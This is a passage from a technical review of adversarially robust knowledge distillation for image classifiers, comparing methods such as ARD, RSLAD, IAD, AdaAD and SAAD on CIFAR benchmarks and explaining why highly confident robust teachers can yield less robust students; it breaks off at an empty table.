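| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
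| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 28.36% | MobileNetV2 | 25.54% | 1.30% |

In the first two rows, the students kept most of the teacher's robustness without training on any attacked images. Clean distillation was also faster than adversarial training, taking about 5 hours instead of 41 for a MobileNetV2 on one graphics card.

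The other rows show that this depends heavily on the teacher. In the third row, the student reached 92.49% accuracy on clean images while its teacher reached only 84.41%, so the student clearly did not copy its teacher. A plausible explanation is that a large network fits its training images so well that its soft labels for them are close to the hard labels. The student then learns roughly what it would have learned from ordinary training.

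Training partly on the real labels has a similar effect. With the ResNet-18 teacher, Goldblum and colleagues reduced the weight on the teacher's predictions from 1 to 0.95, and the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 9.65% while its clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58%. Random flips and crops of the training images raised robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%. Clean distillation controls the student only at the images it trains on, and attacks exploit the student's behavior between them, so augmentation helps by adding more points at which the student must match the teacher.

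### The same students at temperature 30

Goldblum and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 students at a temperature of 30 and tested them at 1, the same mismatch that had made defensive distillation look strong. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, repeated the experiment with this in mind. They distilled two robust teachers into ResNet-50 students on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. They attacked the students with AutoPGD, the form of PGD used in AutoAttack, using 50 steps and ten random restarts.

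At temperature 1 the students looked robust, much as in the original study. When the attack divided the logits by 30, robust accuracy fell to 20.89% for the student of a VGG-11 and to 2.83% for the student of a ResNet-18. Vaishnavi and colleagues concluded that the apparent robustness came from vanishing gradients and that ordinary distillation is not a feasible way to transfer robustness. Their own method, robust representation matching, kept robust accuracy at 46% to 47% in the same test.

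This does not fully refute the original result, because the students, the norm and the budget all differ, and an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is twice the usual one. Goldblum and colleagues had also distilled their ResNet-18 teacher into a MobileNetV2 at temperature 1, the same temperature used in testing. That student still had a robust accuracy of 35.44%, less than three points below the one at temperature 30, and vanishing gradients caused by a high temperature cannot explain this. The full AutoAttack would be a better test, because its Square Attack needs no gradients. Clean distillation probably transfers some real robustness from some teachers, but the amount is too unpredictable for it to replace training on attacked images.

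### Adversarially robust distillation

Goldblum and colleagues' main proposal, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), puts the attack back into training. Write $S$ for the student's predicted probabilities, $T$ for the teacher's, and $D$ for the KL divergence between two predictions. A superscript $\tau$ marks predictions at temperature $\tau$. The student minimises

$$w\tau^2\,D\big(S^\tau(x'),\,T^\tau(x)\big) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,S^\tau(x)\big)$$

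where the attacked image $x'$ comes from

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,S(x')\big)$$

For each batch, training first runs ten steps of PGD against the current student, using the true labels as in ordinary adversarial training. It then updates the student to bring its predictions on the attacked images closer to the teacher's soft labels for the clean images. On CIFAR-10, Goldblum and colleagues set $w = 1$, which removes the second term, so the true labels affect only the attack. The method is then, in effect, adversarial training with the teacher's soft labels replacing the true labels as the student's targets.

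The teacher never has to process an attacked image, so its outputs can be computed once and stored. ARD therefore took almost exactly as long as adversarial training, at 41.06 hours. A faster version, which reuses each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights, took about 5 hours but reached only 37% robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Training of the MobileNetV2 | Clean | Robust (20-step PGD) |
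|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD, WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARD, WideResNet teacher | 55.47% | 27.64% |

The CIFAR-100 result is more impressive. The student came within one percentage point of its adversarially trained teacher's 28.36%, whereas clean distillation from the same teacher had transferred only 1.30%.

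ARD can make a student more robust than its teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into a fresh ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21%. However, that teacher was less robust than an adversarially trained MobileNetV2 with a fifth of its parameters, so some of the gain is probably due to the teacher's low robustness. Distilling the MobileNetV2 into a copy of itself raised robust accuracy by only one percentage point.

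Most of the student's robustness in ARD comes from training on attacked images rather than from the teacher. In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues ran ARD with an ordinary ResNet-18 teacher that has no robustness, and the MobileNetV2 student still reached 44.61% robust accuracy. Using the robust WideResNet as the teacher gives nearly six points more than that, and three and a half more than training with plain labels. An ordinary WideResNet teacher gave only 42.51%, so both non-robust teachers produced a less robust student than plain labels did.

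ARD students were also trained at temperature 30, which raises the same suspicion of vanishing gradients. The suspicion is easier to dismiss here because an ARD student at temperature 1 scored 49.57%. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports AutoAttack results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, with 48.34% for ARD, 46.32% for adversarial training and 47.17% for TRADES. ARD's advantage in that comparison is smaller than under PGD.

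### Soft labels in the attack as well

ARD replaces the label in the outer loss and keeps it in the attack. Zi and colleagues removed it from both. Their method, robust soft label adversarial distillation (RSLAD), minimises

$$(1-w)\,D\big(S(x),\,T(x)\big) + w\,D\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big)$$

RSLAD fixes the temperature at 1. Its attack searches for the image on which the student's prediction differs most from the teacher's clean prediction, whereas an attack on the label searches for the image on which the student gives the true class the lowest probability. For example, if the teacher assigns a picture of a cat 60% cat, 35% dog and 5% truck, two attacked versions might both reduce the student's cat probability to 30%, with one raising dog to 65% and the other raising truck to 65%. The cross-entropy with the label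 is 1.20 for both, so an attack on the label would rate them equally. The KL divergence, with the teacher's distribution first, is 0.20 for the dog version and 0.97 for the truck version. RSLAD therefore trains on the truck version, in which the student favors a class that the teacher considers unlikely.

With a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher, a ResNet-18 student scored 51.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ARD scored 49.19% and TRADES 49.23%. Part of the difference is training time, since RSLAD ran for 300 passes over the data and ARD for 200. Zi and colleagues separated the contributions:

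| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD, 300 passes | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD with RSLAD's attack | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| ARD with RSLAD's outer loss | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

About half a point of the 2.3 comes from the longer schedule. Neither change does much alone, but together they give 1.8 points. Goldblum and colleagues had already tried an attack that maximises KL divergence, and found that it lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Zi and colleagues gained 0.65 points from that change alone, which is not much larger than the standard error of about 0.5, so the disagreement may be noise.

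The source of the soft labels matters more than their softness. Zi and colleagues ran RSLAD with three kinds of soft label. Labels from an ordinary teacher gave 42.87% accuracy under AutoAttack, below the 45.83% from plain adversarial training. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the true class to the others and needs no teacher, gave 47.88%. Labels from a robust teacher gave 51.49%. The margin over label smoothing, about 3.6 points, is the best estimate here of how much the robust teacher's predictions for individual images contribute.

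Robust soft labels also nearly eliminated robust overfitting. RSLAD's accuracy under AutoAttack fell 0.17 points from its best checkpoint to its last, compared with 2.19 for adversarial training. The label-smoothing version lost almost four points, so the softness of the labels doesn't explain this benefit either.

### When the teacher fails on the student's attacks

The attacks used in this kind of training are made against the student, and the teacher may classify them poorly. In *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that a robust teacher's accuracy on the student's attacked images fell steadily during the student's training. Their explanation is that as the student grows more robust, fooling it requires harder attacks, which differ from those the teacher was trained on.

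Their remedy is introspective adversarial distillation (IAD). It keeps the ordinary attack on the label and adds a term to the outer loss. In the version built on ARD, the student minimises

$$D\big(S(x'),\,T(x)\big) + \big(1 - p^{\beta}\big)\,D\big(S(x'),\,S(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the true class on the attacked image. The added term is the KL term of TRADES, and it counts for more when the teacher does badly. The student's predictions are poor early in training, so the added term has no weight for the first 60 of the 200 passes on CIFAR-10.

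With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the main experiments, the correction is small. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of 90% on the attacked image, the added term has a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the teacher's term. The weight is 0.07 at 50% and only 0.37 at 1%. The reasoning also has a gap. The teacher's failures on attacked images would make its predictions for those images bad targets, but ARD uses the teacher's prediction for the clean image as its target, and the clean image does not change during training.

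The gains are correspondingly small. With a ResNet-18 teacher and student on CIFAR-10, IAD scored 48.66% under AutoAttack and ARD 48.05%. With a TRADES teacher, IAD scored 50.17% and ARD 49.92%. Zi and colleagues, using a larger teacher, measured 49.10% for IAD and 49.19% for ARD. IAD may have a small benefit, but these experiments are not precise enough to establish it.

### Following the teacher across the whole budget

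ARD, RSLAD and IAD all give the student the same target everywhere within the budget, namely the teacher's prediction for the clean image. The teacher itself does not behave like that. It might give a clean picture 90% cat and a slightly altered version 60%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argue that a fixed target makes the student too smooth and costs it clean accuracy. In their method, AdaAD, the teacher processes the attacked image too:

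$$\min_\theta \; D\big(S(x'),\,T(x')\big), \qquad x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(S(x'),\,T(x')\big)$$

The full loss can also include a term for the clean image, but the main experiments give it no weight. The attack searches the whole perturbation budget for the altered image on which the two networks' predictions differ most. If both networks give an altered image a 60% probability of being a cat, the loss is zero under AdaAD, whereas ARD would push the student's prediction back towards 90%.

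AdaAD outperformed TRADES with both of the CIFAR-10 teachers that Huang and colleagues tried. A ResNet-18 student scored 50.06% under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and 51.37% with a more robust WideResNet-34-20, compared with 49.21% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 86.75% and 85.58% respectively, compared with 83.00% for TRADES. AdaIAD, which adds IAD's correction to AdaAD, raised robust accuracy to 50.74% and 52.96%.

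AdaAD also works with a much larger perturbation budget in training. When Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 and still tested at 8/255, the robust accuracy of the AdaAD student of the WideResNet-34-20 improved to 54.23%, 1.75 points above the best RobustBench entry for a ResNet-18 without extra data. Every other method they tried dropped below 60% clean and 40% robust accuracy at that budget. This makes sense because a change of 32/255 can alter the content of a small image considerably. A fixed target doesn't reflect that change, while AdaAD's target changes with the teacher's prediction.

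There is no sign that the improvement comes from gradient masking. The AdaAD student lost 5.0 points of accuracy between ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, compared with 5.2 for plain adversarial training. AdaAD's drawback is that each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher as well as the student. By Goldblum and colleagues' count, a WideResNet-34-10 requires about 12 times as much arithmetic as a ResNet-18, so an AdaAD attack on a ResNet-18 student with that teacher takes about 13 times as much computation as an attack on the student alone.

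### Does the teacher's output on attacked images help or hurt?

Goldblum and colleagues had tried something close to AdaAD's target. They replaced the teacher's clean prediction in the ARD loss with its prediction for the attacked image, and both clean and robust accuracy fell. They gave no figures. The methods differ in what the attack maximises, and that may reconcile the two findings:

| Method | What the attack maximises | Target for the student's prediction on the attacked image |
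|---|---|---|
| ARD | Cross-entropy with the label | Teacher's prediction for the clean image |
| Goldblum and colleagues' variant | Cross-entropy with the label | Teacher's prediction for the attacked image |
| RSLAD | Divergence from the teacher's clean prediction | Teacher's prediction for the clean image |
| IAD | Cross-entropy with the label | Teacher's clean prediction, plus the student's own |
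| AdaAD | Divergence from the teacher on the same attacked image | Teacher's prediction for the attacked image |

An attack on the label searches for images that the student misclassifies, and adversarial examples often fool more than one network. According to Zhu and colleagues, the teacher is therefore also wrong on many of these images, and increasingly so as training proceeds. A student that copies the teacher's wrong outputs learns its mistakes. The student may also learn little from these images, since the loss is small when both networks make the same mistake. AdaAD's attack avoids such images because it searches for ones on which the networks disagree.

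Results for adversarial knowledge distillation (AKD) provide a partial test of whether the attack matters. AKD's attack uses the true label, and its training target mixes that label with the teacher's prediction for the attacked image. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, AKD scored 48.37% and 49.26% with the two teachers, 1.7 and 2.1 points below AdaAD. These gaps are consistent with the attack mattering, but the label in AKD's target may also contribute to them.

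When the teacher is not robust, it is critical whether the student copies its output on clean or attacked images. According to *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022), an AKD student loses all its robustness if it learns only from an ordinary teacher's outputs, while an RSLAD student keeps some. An ordinary teacher usually classifies the clean image correctly but almost always misclassifies the attacked one. The teacher's output on attacked images is worth copying if the teacher is robust and the attack searches for disagreement. Otherwise, the clean prediction is the safer target and takes far less compute.

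### Two teachers and intermediate steps

A student that copies only a robust teacher tends to inherit its lower clean accuracy, so several methods add an ordinary teacher. Zhu and colleagues tested one of these methods, from 2021, which they call AKD². Half of its loss comes from a robust teacher, a quarter from an ordinary teacher and a quarter from the label, all computed on the attacked image.

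On a ResNet-18 with a TRADES teacher, AKD² had a clean accuracy of 83.49%, two points above ARD, but its AutoAttack score was 1.4 points lower, at 48.52%. But on the larger WideResNet-34-10, AKD²'s clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher than ARD's with an adversarially trained teacher and 1.4 points higher with a TRADES teacher, and its robust accuracy was also slightly higher in both cases. A small student may lack the capacity to match two teachers whose predictions differ.

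MTARD (2022) instead has the ordinary teacher supervise the clean images and the robust teacher supervise the attacked ones, so the student never copies the ordinary teacher's unreliable predictions on attacked images. During training, MTARD adjusts the weight given to each teacher so that neither dominates. CIARD (2025) also uses two teachers. It adds a loss to reduce the conflict between them and keeps retraining the robust teacher on new attacks, which addresses the decline that Zhu and colleagues observed.

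*Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples* (CVPR 2024) uses more of the attack's images instead of more teachers. PGD alters an image in steps, producing a new version at each one, and the other methods use only the last version. This method aligns the student with the teacher at every step and gives more weight to the informative ones. The attack already produces the intermediate images, but each one included in the loss requires further passes through the networks. ProARD (2025) reduces computation by training one adjustable network from which users can extract robust students of many sizes.

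### Which gains hold under AutoAttack

Three of these papers ran AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 student with the same 8/255 budget, and several of the methods appear in more than one. Their CIFAR-10 results do not agree well:

| Method | Zi and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | Zhu and colleagues, ResNet-18 teacher (TRADES) | AdaAD paper, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | AdaAD paper, WideResNet-34-20 teacher |
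|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 45.83% | 46.70% | 47.69% | 47.69% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.23% | 49.47% | 49.21% | 49.21% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 49.92% | 48.62% | 48.07% |
| IAD | 49.10% | 50.17% | 48.82% | 49.85% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | – | 48.45% | 48.66% |
| AdaAD | – | – | 50.06% | 51.37% |

ARD beats plain adversarial training in every column, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. Compared with TRADES, its results range from more than a point worse to half a point better, so the early claims for ARD depend partly on comparison with a weak baseline. In the AdaAD paper, ARD also does worse with the more robust of the two teachers, a problem that Lee and Chung later found in other distillation methods.

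Reported results differ most for RSLAD, which is 2.3 points ahead of TRADES in its own paper but behind TRADES in the AdaAD paper. In the AdaAD paper, Huang and colleagues used different teachers, trained RSLAD for 200 passes instead of 300, and set its weight $w$ to 1, which removes the term for clean images. Any of these changes could have lowered its score by a point or two, so it is unclear whether RSLAD or AdaAD is better on CIFAR-10. Only the AdaAD paper reports AdaAD's lead over TRADES, but the lead is consistent there, including with MobileNetV2 as the student.

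The results on CIFAR-100 are much more consistent. With a ResNet-18 student, ARD beat TRADES by 1.7 points in Zi and colleagues' tests, by 1.9 in Zhu and colleagues' and by 1.0 in Huang and colleagues'. RSLAD beat TRADES by 2.8 points in both papers that tested it, although their training schedules differed. It even beat AdaAD, 27.77% to 26.74%, and only AdaIAD scored higher, at 27.98%. With 100 classes, many of them similar, a bare label may leave out more information than it does with ten, so a teacher's soft labels would add more.

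## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

ARD's worse result with the more robust of the two AdaAD teachers was not an isolated case. Lee and Chung took 15 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, distilled each into a ResNet-18 with six methods, and compared the students with a ResNet-18 trained by TRADES without a teacher. They examined four of the teachers more closely, using RSLAD each time:

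| Teacher | Teacher under AutoAttack | Student under AutoAttack | Student's drop from best to last (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |
| None (TRADES) | – | 46.46% | – |

The WideResNet-94-16 ranks first on the leaderboard, but its student is 8 points less robust than the student of a teacher that scores 17 points lower. The WideResNet-94-16's student is also less robust than the network trained without a teacher. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its students' average robust accuracy is about −0.33.

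The TRADES baseline here is lower than the 49.2% to 49.5% that three earlier papers measured for a ResNet-18. Compared with those earlier figures, only three of the 15 teachers produce students that beat TRADES on average. One of the three is the WideResNet-34-20 that Huang and colleagues used for AdaAD, which helps explain why the problem attracted little attention at first.

### Is the teacher too large?

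The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a large teacher's predictions are too complex for a small student to match. Zi and colleagues proposed it after using RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student with each of six teachers. The student's robustness rose with the size of the teacher up to a WideResNet-34-10, about 4.5 times as large as the student, and then fell, an effect they called robust saturation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the same explanation in *MMARD* after a similar test with four teachers.

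Neither experiment isolates the effect of teacher size. Zi and colleagues' four smaller teachers were TRADES models, while the two largest came from another group that used a different training recipe, so the recipe changed at the same point where the student's robustness began to fall. The *MMARD* test covered only the first 50 passes over the data, whereas in Lee and Chung's runs robust accuracy usually peaked around pass 100 to 110 and fell afterwards.

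Lee and Chung's 15 teachers allow a better comparison, because several of them have the same architecture:

| Teacher architecture | Parameters | Average robust accuracy of the students, by teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 45.37% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 41.81%, 42.05%, 48.10%, 48.50% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | 50.34% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 46.40%, 48.18%, 50.20% |

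Teachers of identical size give results almost seven points apart. The ResNet-18 teacher has no capacity gap, but its students are still worse than TRADES. A teacher 16 times larger produces some of the best students. Across the full set of teachers, the correlation between a teacher's parameter count and its students' robustness is only 0.06.

Self-distillation removes the size difference. In a later paper, Lee and Chung trained one ResNet-18 adversarially and saved it twice, at its peak robust accuracy and at the end of training, when it had overfitted. A new ResNet-18 distilled from the first copy hardly overfitted, but one distilled from the second overfitted badly. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* had similarly reported in 2022 that stopping the teacher's training early made a student of the same capacity more robust but somewhat lowered its clean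 accuracy. One reason it suggested is that an early-stopped teacher is less confident.

### Confident labels and adversarial variance

The good teachers were less confident than the bad ones. Lee and Chung perturbed training images to fool the students, then gave the perturbed images to the teachers. Both groups of teachers usually classified these images correctly, but those with poor students gave nearly all the probability to one class, while those with good students spread it more widely. The usual measure of this spread is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ when ten classes are equally probable.

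To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung split the student's expected loss under attack into bias and variance. Imagine training the same student on many different training sets and attacking each copy on one test image. Let $\hat p$ be a copy's prediction for its attacked image, and let $\bar p$ be the geometric mean of these predictions, rescaled to add up to one. For an image with true class $y$,

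$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p_y\big] = \underbrace{-\log \bar p_y}_{\text{adversarial bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, \hat p)\big]}_{\text{adversarial variance}}$$

where the expectation runs over training sets. (The general version has a third term for uncertainty in the label itself.) Suppose two copies see a cat under attack, and one gives 90% cat and 10% dog while the other gives 30% and 70%. Their rescaled geometric mean is 66% cat. The average loss is 0.65, of which 0.41 is bias and 0.24 is variance. High variance means that the response to an attack depends heavily on which images happened to be in the training set.

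Lee and Chung estimated the variance by training one student on each half of CIFAR-10 and repeating this with a second random split. The variance was 0.0059 for students of the WideResNet-34-10 and 0.3058 for students of the WideResNet-28-10. Students with higher variance overfitted more.

These teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so an experiment that changed only confidence gives stronger evidence. Lee and Chung took the WideResNet-70-16, a good teacher, and mixed the true label into its predictions in increasing proportions. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily with the share of the true label. Sharpening a good teacher's outputs towards the correct answer is therefore enough to make it a worse teacher.

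### Do the student's attacks affect the teacher?

Lee and Chung then asked why some teachers stay so confident on the student's attacked images. Their answer is that attacks made against the student often fail to affect the teacher. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the change that attacks the teacher. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

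An image is transferable if the teacher's prediction under the student's attack is at least as close to its prediction under its own attack as to its clean prediction. Suppose a teacher assigns "cat" a probability of 95% on a clean image and 55% under its own attack. The image is transferable if the student's attack lowers the probability to 70%, but not if it lowers it only to 93%. The teacher can still classify a transferable image correctly. In the two cases that Lee and Chung checked, it was rarely wrong, with accuracy above 94% even on the images with the most uncertain predictions.

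| Teacher | Transferable share of training images | Student's adversarial variance |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 98.1% | 0.0059 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 67.7% | 0.0267 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 19.9% | 0.0834 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 14.9% | 0.3058 |

Across all 15 teachers, the transferable share correlates at about 0.94 with the students' average robust accuracy. The share is therefore an excellent indicator of student robustness, but it may not cause it. It depends on the student as well as the teacher, so a student that becomes robust for some other reason could also produce attacks that transfer better.

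A direct test gave mixed results. With the WideResNet-94-16 as the teacher, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 passes and then divided the images into 4,839 transferable ones and 45,161 others. Robust accuracy was 44.42% after further training on all the images, 44.00% after further training on only the transferable ones, and 43.05% after further training on only the others. Less than a tenth of the data therefore did as well as all of it, within the margin of error. But if non-transferable images were the only problem, removing them should have raised robustness well above 44%. The loss of so much data may have cancelled the benefit.

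### Reweighting the images

Sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD) keeps every image but multiplies its distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image, $H(T(x+\delta_S))$. A prediction of 60% cat, 35% dog and 5% truck gives a weight of 0.82, while one of 99% cat and 1% dog gives a weight of 0.06. Methods such as AdaAD already run the teacher on the attacked image, so the weight takes almost no extra computation.

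Entropy is used as a proxy for transferability because measuring transferability directly would require attacking the teacher too. Lee and Chung derive a lower bound on how far an image exceeds the transferability threshold, $H(T(x+\delta_S)) + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest class probability that the teacher gives under its own attack. They acknowledge that the bound is not very informative for confident teachers, but it can't establish that an image is transferable for any teacher, except in the trivial case of uniform predictions. With $C$ classes, the entropy is at most $\log C$ and $m$ is at most $1/C$, so the bound is never above zero. The case for entropy is therefore empirical. For one teacher, it ranked a random transferable image above a random non-transferable one 77% of the time.

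SAAD applies these weights to AdaAD combined with IGDM, a method covered in the next section. The AutoAttack results are:

| Dataset and student | Teacher | TRADES | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-94-16 | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | WideResNet-94-16 | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
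| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-20 | 46.46% | 52.55% | 52.69% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | WideResNet-70-16 | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

SAAD makes the students of bad teachers more robust but has no real effect with a good teacher, the WideResNet-34-20. Part of its advantage over IGDM comes from averaging the student's weights over the last half of training, which reduces overfitting by itself. The other methods in the table do not average weights. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to IGDM with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, the student's robust accuracy rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, which cut SAAD's lead from 5.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

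A simpler remedy is also available, which is to choose a different teacher. AdaAD without reweighting reached 53.24% with the WideResNet-34-10, the weakest of the original four teachers. That is almost three points more than SAAD reached with the strongest. Choosing the teacher well therefore helps more than reweighting, so SAAD is for cases where the teacher is fixed.

The failure is also less severe on the other datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, even the worst distillation method beat TRADES by more than four points, although Lee and Chung classify the teacher used there as ineffective.

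### Images that the student cannot learn robustly

In the later paper, Lee and Chung look for the cause of poor transferability in particular training images. To find these images, they trained 60 models of the same architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers. They took each model at its peak robust test accuracy, before it overfitted, and attacked it with ten-step PGD on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They put the images that all 60 models misclassified in the robustly unlearnable set and those that all 60 classified correctly in the learnable set.

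| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Capacity thus matters after all, but through individual images rather than overall size. A large teacher may have learned an image robustly that a small student cannot, and if it is confident about that image, the student has a target it can't reach by legitimate means. (Lee and Chung's CIFAR-100 table contains exactly the same two totals for the WideResNet-34-10, so one pair is probably a copying error. The trend doesn't depend on it.)

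"Unlearnable" is a strong word for what they measured. A larger network may also memorise difficult images sooner, and so classify them correctly at its peak without learning anything general from them. The counts of unlearnable images for the large networks could therefore be too low.

A test with random labels supports the idea that the ResNet-18 learns nothing useful from the unlearnable images. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of those images, left the other labels correct and ran plain adversarial training. The network eventually fitted nearly all the shuffled labels, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the same number of learnable images greatly reduced robust test accuracy.

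### A two-layer model

Lee and Chung then built a mathematical model small enough to analyse. An input consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One patch contains the signal and the others contain random noise. In a learnable image the signal is $\alpha y\,\mathbf{u}$, and in an unlearnable one it is $\alpha y\,\mathbf{v}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The student has $m$ filters with weight vectors $\mathbf{w}_r$, and its output simplifies to

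$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle \mathbf{w}_r, \mathbf{x}_p\rangle^3$$

A positive output means a prediction of $+1$. The weights must stay perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$ throughout training, so the student gets no information from the signal in an unlearnable image.

Two teachers classify the learnable images correctly and with great confidence, and differ only on the unlearnable ones. The good teacher does not use $\mathbf{v}$ either, so it gives each label a probability of one half. The bad teacher uses $\mathbf{v}$ to classify these images correctly and confidently. It is the better classifier, and "bad" refers only to its effect on this student.

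The reason for the difference is visible in the gradient of the distillation loss. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the true label and $s$ the student's probability for it on the attacked image. Each update pushes the student's margin towards the true label with a force proportional to

$$q - s$$

The proof follows this force through training:

1. All learnable images have the direction $\mathbf{u}$ in common, so their updates add up and the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ first.
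2. The student becomes confident on the learnable images, $s$ approaches $q$, and the force from them fades.
3. On an unlearnable image, the student starts near $s = 1/2$. With the bad teacher, $q$ is almost 1, so a force of about one half remains.
4. The weights cannot grow along $\mathbf{v}$, so the only way to raise the margin is to grow along the noise patches of that particular image. The cube in the output makes this slow at first and then increasingly fast, until the student has memorised the noise.
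5. An attacker can now add the memorised noise direction to a new image and overpower the signal $\mathbf{u}$.

With the good teacher, $q$ is also one half, so the force in the third step is almost zero and memorisation does not begin.

The dichotomy theorem shows that, with high probability, the student learns $\mathbf{u}$ under either teacher. Under the good teacher, its response to noise stays at the level of its random starting weights, and its robust test error on learnable images tends to zero. Under the bad teacher, it memorises the noise of at least one unlearnable image, and its robust test error is at least $1/2 - o(1)$, which is no better than guessing. The guarantee for the good teacher holds for a limited training time, but that time is longer than the student needs to memorise noise under the bad teacher. A companion theorem shows that plain adversarial training has the same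 two outcomes, depending on whether the data include unlearnable images. The outcomes match because a very confident teacher's soft labels are practically the same as hard labels.

The student learns $\mathbf{u}$ before it memorises noise only if the signal is strong enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, memorising noise takes $N\big(\alpha/(\sigma_n\sqrt d)\big)^3$ times as long as learning $\mathbf{u}$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $\sigma_n\sqrt d$ is the typical length of a noise patch. In Lee and Chung's simulation, with 200 images, a signal of 5 and noise of length 4, this factor is about 390. As the theorem predicts, the simulated student with the bad teacher reached 100% robust accuracy in training while its test accuracy collapsed. With the good teacher, its test accuracy held.

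The same pattern appeared on real images when Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, a ResNet-18 overfitted more under plain adversarial training and with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, but not with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher. The WideResNet-34-10's student also never reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, as expected if it did not fit the unlearnable ones.

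The model also predicts that an overfitted student will keep its accuracy on clean images. Under plain adversarial training, about 10% of test images are robustly classified when robust accuracy peaks but not at the end of training. The final network still classifies more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack but almost none under an attack at the full budget, so overfitting mainly made it more sensitive to perturbations of them.

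### Two teachers, five methods

If the teacher's confidence is the deciding factor, it should affect the student under any distillation loss. Lee and Chung compared two teachers under five distillation methods, using a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The low-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-70-16, has a robust accuracy of 66.10% and an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-34-20, has a robust accuracy of 57.71% and an average entropy of 1.882 on those images.

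| Method | Student of low-entropy teacher, AutoAttack | Student of high-entropy teacher, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
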